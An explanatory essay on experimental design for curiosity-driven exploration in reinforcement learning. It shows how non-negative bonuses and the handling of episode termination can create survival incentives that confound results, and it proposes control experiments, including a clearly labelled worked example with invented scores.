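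Agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70 percent. For most of the training period, the figures were 71 and 67 percent. Luck is a poor explanation, because if curiosity had no effect and each game were a separate coin toss, an agent would beat random play in 36 or more of 48 games less than once in 1,000 tries. Beating random play is a weak test, though, because a game counts no matter how small the gain. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents sometimes did worse than random play.

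If an experiment removes the done signal, a positive average bonus cannot by itself explain the higher scores. But an agent can still learn to survive because a restart returns it to familiar states, where the bonus is small. In a game that rewards survival, this also raises its score.

The games may also favor curious agents. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers arrange games so that players keep meeting new things as they progress, in which case seeking novelty would also tend to raise the score. A curious agent might do less well in an environment that wasn't designed to be interesting.

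The study has no matching runs with the done signal left on, so it can't show how much the signal contributed to the earlier results. Burda and colleagues turned the signal back on when they combined curiosity with task rewards in five Atari games. They trained three agents per setting and weighted the curiosity bonus at 0.01. The mean score improved in four games and fell in the fifth, Private Eye. The table shows the loss and three of the four gains.

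| Game | Task reward only | Task reward and curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 999 | 1,165 |
| Venture | 0 | 416 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 1,783 | 2,505 |
| Private Eye | 5,020 | 3,037 |

The mean for Venture has a standard error of 416, as it would if one run scored 1,248 points and two scored none. Because the bonus was never negative and the returns excluded any reward after the end of an episode, a survival incentive could have contributed to any of these gains. Burda and colleagues include the comparison only for completeness.

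### Rallies in Pong

Episode length is hardest to interpret when it is the main result. In two-player Pong, Burda and colleagues had a single curiosity-driven agent control both paddles. They measured episode length because a point for one side is a point against the other, so the score doesn't measure how well the agent plays. Episodes grew longer during training as the rallies lengthened. Eventually, the games lasted so long that they reached a limit of the emulator, which began to cycle through random background colors and stopped responding to the agent's actions.

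If the done signal had been on, longer episodes would not have been evidence of curiosity, because any positive reward would have favored prolonging a game of Pong by keeping either side from scoring. With the signal off, a constant reward cannot explain the long rallies. The agent may have found them hard to predict, or it may have avoided the familiar serve that follows each point. Episode length can't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't measure how often the players hit the ball. A count of hits per 1,000 steps would measure that. Burda and colleagues counted bounces in one of the robot tasks, where an agent juggled two balls with a paddle.

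For ordinary Pong against the computer, the researchers reported both episode length and score. Episodes grew longer while the score levelled off, so they concluded that the agent was maximising bounces rather than points. A reader who saw only the score would have thought that the agent had stopped learning, and one who saw only the length would have thought that it was getting better at winning.

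### Two tasks with opposite rewards

An agent biased toward long episodes should do badly on tasks where short ones are better. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a pair of tasks based on this principle, adapted from the three-state example by Kostrikov and colleagues. The tasks are part of a test suite for programs that learn from human demonstrations or preferences.

In both tasks, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. The only difference is the reward:

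- **EarlyTerm+** gives +1 at every step, so the best policy is to keep alternating.
- **EarlyTerm−** gives −1 at every step, so the best policy is to leave as soon as possible.

Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of the imitation method GAIL, with 15 training runs each. Two of them matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random play on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. Although all three nominally implement the same algorithm, the third had the opposite bias about ending an episode from the other two. Freire and colleagues warn that this bias can be a "major confounder" in tasks where episodes vary in length.

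The first two implementations would have appeared to learn perfectly from the expert if they had been tested only in EarlyTerm+. Imitation agents with an uninformative positive reward can look successful in Hopper for the same reason.

The pair of tasks could also test exploration bonuses, although Freire and colleagues did not use it that way. The experimenter would train an agent on the bonus alone and use the +1 and −1 rewards only for scoring. The two tasks would then be identical to the agent, so it would behave the same way in both. Its scores would show whether the bonus leads it to stay or leave. With a limit of ten steps, an agent that always stays scores +10 in one task and −10 in the other, while an agent that leaves after two steps scores +2 and −2.

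With only three states, the agent would soon learn them all and its RND bonus would shrink to almost nothing, leaving it little reason to stay or leave. The experimenter would therefore have to record its behaviour from the start of training. E3B clears its memory after each episode, so its bonus should influence the agent for longer.

### A task in which no positive bonus changes the best policy

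Malegaonkar and colleagues analyse a task where a bonus and the task reward favour the same behaviour. In TinyReproduce, the agent watches a sequence of ten symbols, each drawn from a set of four, then must repeat them in reverse order. The episode ends at the first mistake. The agent receives 0.1 immediately after each correct symbol in the dense version, and the total at the end in the sparse version.

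Their Proposition 4 covers any bonus that is never negative and depends only on what the agent has observed so far in the episode. Adding such a bonus doesn't change the set of best policies, whatever its weight. In the sparse version, this also requires γ to be above 0.9. With a lower γ, the agent might gain by deliberately making a mistake to collect a partial reward sooner. The experiments used a γ of at least 0.99.

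The proof compares two attempts at the same sequence, one with more correct symbols than the other. The agent cannot influence which symbols it sees, and it always sees the same observation while repeating them, so its actions affect its observations only by changing how long the episode lasts. The attempt with more correct symbols lasts at least as long as the other and begins with the same observations. It collects the same bonuses until the other attempt ends, and any later bonuses are zero or positive. Its task return is also strictly higher, so a policy that repeats every symbol correctly is best with or without the bonus.

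For example, in an undiscounted sequence of three symbols, the bonuses might be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the symbols and 0.1 for each step after the first answer.

| Correct symbols | Task reward | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.2 |

The third correct symbol adds no bonus, because the episode ends at that step whether the answer is right or wrong.

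A constant reward also meets the proposition's conditions. If it were the only reward, an ideal agent would repeat the first nine of ten symbols correctly, and its choice for the last would not affect its total reward. As in Breakout, an agent can do well in TinyReproduce just by prolonging the episode, so a good result would not show that it had explored. Because the sequence is fixed, there is nothing to explore anyway.

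The proposition concerns only the best policy, so it does not predict how well an agent learns. In the invisible-path task, a small reward for revisiting tiles had wrecked learning even though the best policy stayed the same. Malegaonkar and colleagues therefore also measured how bonuses affected success rates in TinyReproduce, with ten runs per setting. No bonus changed a success rate by more than 0.08.

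NovelD is a useful comparison for this figure because its measured bonus in this task was zero. One network still succeeded in 40 percent of sparse-version episodes with NovelD and 33 percent without it. A bonus of zero cannot guide an agent, so this difference is probably due to chance. E3B's bonus was about 0.015 per step, and its effects were no larger than about 0.03 in either direction.

Only one effect was statistically distinguishable from zero, a gain of 0.018 for one network with E3B. At the 95 percent level, chance alone would produce one such result on average among the 20 comparisons for networks with memory.

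### Whether a lost life ends the episode

Many Atari games give the player several lives, so the experimenter has to decide whether an episode ends when the agent loses a life or only at game over. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) note in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* that ending the episode at a lost life may help an agent learn quickly what death means, but in their standard setting for Atari games they end it only at game over.

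The choice can greatly change the survival incentive. Suppose the agent receives a constant bonus b per step, γ is 0.99, and each later life lasts 100 steps. The agent can lose its current life now or 100 steps from now. The table shows how much discounted bonus it gives up by losing the life now.

| Lives left after this one | If a lost life ends the episode | If only game over ends it |
|---|---|---|
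| 0 | 63.4b | 63.4b |
| 1 | 63.4b | 23.2b |
| 2 | 63.4b | 8.5b |
| 4 | 63.4b | 1.1b |

Every life matters equally if losing one ends the episode. If the episode ends only at game over, losing an early life brings the end closer, but the end is still distant, so discounting makes the loss small. An agent may therefore take less care with its first lives than with its last. Two studies that use the same game and bonus can find different effects of curiosity because they end episodes differently.

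The experimenter should measure the score over whole games, whatever rule applies during training. Otherwise, an agent in the life-loss condition would have only one life in which to score, and its results would not be comparable.

### Controls for an exploration experiment

These cases suggest six checks for an experiment with a bonus that is never negative. The last column gives the result to expect if the bonus helps only by making the agent survive.

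| Check | Expected result if only survival matters |
|---|---|
| Replace the bonus with a constant of the same average size | The score stays the same |
| Replace the bonus with zero | The gain disappears |
| Train with the done signal on and off | The gain appears only with the signal on |
| Report episode length beside the score | The agent lives longer but scores no faster |
| End episodes at a lost life, then only at game over | The gain is larger when a lost life ends the episode |
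| Add a task in which long survival is bad | The bonus lowers the score |

The experimenter should adjust the control agent's constant reward during training as the curious agent's bonus changes. A novelty bonus might average 0.5 at first and 0.01 later. A constant fixed at 0.5 would keep outweighing the task reward long after the real bonus had faded, and one fixed at 0.01 would be too small to reproduce the strong early incentive. The experimenter can record the average bonus at each stage of the curious agent's training and give the control agent that amount at the same stage.

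A stricter control is to shuffle the recorded bonuses, which keeps their average and spread but breaks the link between the bonus and the agent's surroundings. The random rewards in the Doom maze are a similar control, but Pathak and colleagues do not state the averages of those rewards, and rewards that average zero create no survival incentive.

With a bonus of zero and no task reward, the agent has nothing to learn from, so it should stay close to random play. If the experiment includes a task reward, the same control measures what the agent can learn from that reward alone. A constant reward with the done signal off should not change the best policy either. If agents trained that way still learn to survive, the program is probably cutting off the return somewhere, for instance by treating a time limit or a lost life as a termination.

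Changing how the done signal is handled does not replace the constant-reward control. RND's comparison of episodic and non-episodic returns in Montezuma's Revenge changed how the agents valued a game over, but both groups received a novelty bonus. It therefore measured how cutting off returns at game over affected novelty-seeking agents, but not how much of their score a constant reward could have produced.

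Comparing bonuses of different sizes can also test whether a bonus works by turning a negative reward positive. In the version of the invisible-path task with a penalty for each step off the path, agents without a bonus learned to stay on tiles they knew to be safe and never reached the goal. E3B's bonus per step averaged 2.6 times the penalty and NovelD's only 0.3 times, but the same network reached a success rate of 0.58 with E3B and 0.59 with NovelD. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that the bonuses did not work by outweighing the penalty.

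This is good evidence against a simple effect of the reward's sign, but individual steps can differ greatly from the average. NovelD gives most of its bonus on a few first visits, and on those steps the bonus may well have been larger than the penalty.

### A worked example with invented scores

Suppose an experimenter trains agents on a game like Breakout without task reward and measures their average score and episode length.

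| Reward during training | Score, signal on | Length, signal on | Score, signal off | Length, signal off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 200 | 2 | 200 |
| Constant | 60 | 1,500 | 2 | 200 |
| Curiosity | 100 | 2,000 | 44 | 1,100 |

With the done signal on, an experimenter who compared the curious agent only with random play would report a gain of 98 points. The constant reward alone produces 58 of those points, so the experimenter can attribute at most 40 to differences in the curiosity bonus between states.

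Part of those 40 points still comes from longer survival, though a constant reward could not produce this extra survival. With the signal on, the curious agent lives 1.33 times as long as the constant-reward agent and scores 1.25 times as fast, at 0.05 points per step instead of 0.04. Together, these differences make its score 1.67 times as high.

With the signal off, the constant reward has no effect and curiosity adds 42 points. This is close to the 40 with the signal on, but the two figures don't have to agree. If the game had a maximum score of 70, for instance, curiosity could add little with the signal on because the constant reward would already bring the score close to the maximum. The 42 points also include whatever the agent gains by avoiding a boring restart.

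The experimenter could then repeat the runs with the signal on and let each lost life end the episode. Suppose the constant-reward agent now scores 75 over a whole game and the curious agent scores 105. The curious agent's lead over the constant-reward agent has shrunk from 40 points to 30, although the curiosity bonus is the same. Its lead over random play has grown from 98 points to 103, so an experimenter without the constant-reward control would report that curiosity had become more useful.

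Measuring these differences as precisely as a single average takes more training runs, because the errors add up. If each average score has a standard error of 5 points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 7, and the change from one such difference to another has a standard error of 10. An advantage of 40 points would stand out, but a drop in that advantage from 40 to 30 could easily be due to chance.

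Finally, suppose the experimenter tests the same bonuses in a maze where reaching the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Agents reach the exit in 10 percent of episodes with no bonus, 2 percent with a constant bonus and 60 percent with a curiosity bonus. A survival incentive cannot explain the 60 percent, because it discourages agents from reaching the exit. If the curious agents had also reached the exit in only 2 percent of episodes, their 100 points in the first game would be much weaker evidence that curiosity helps agents explore.
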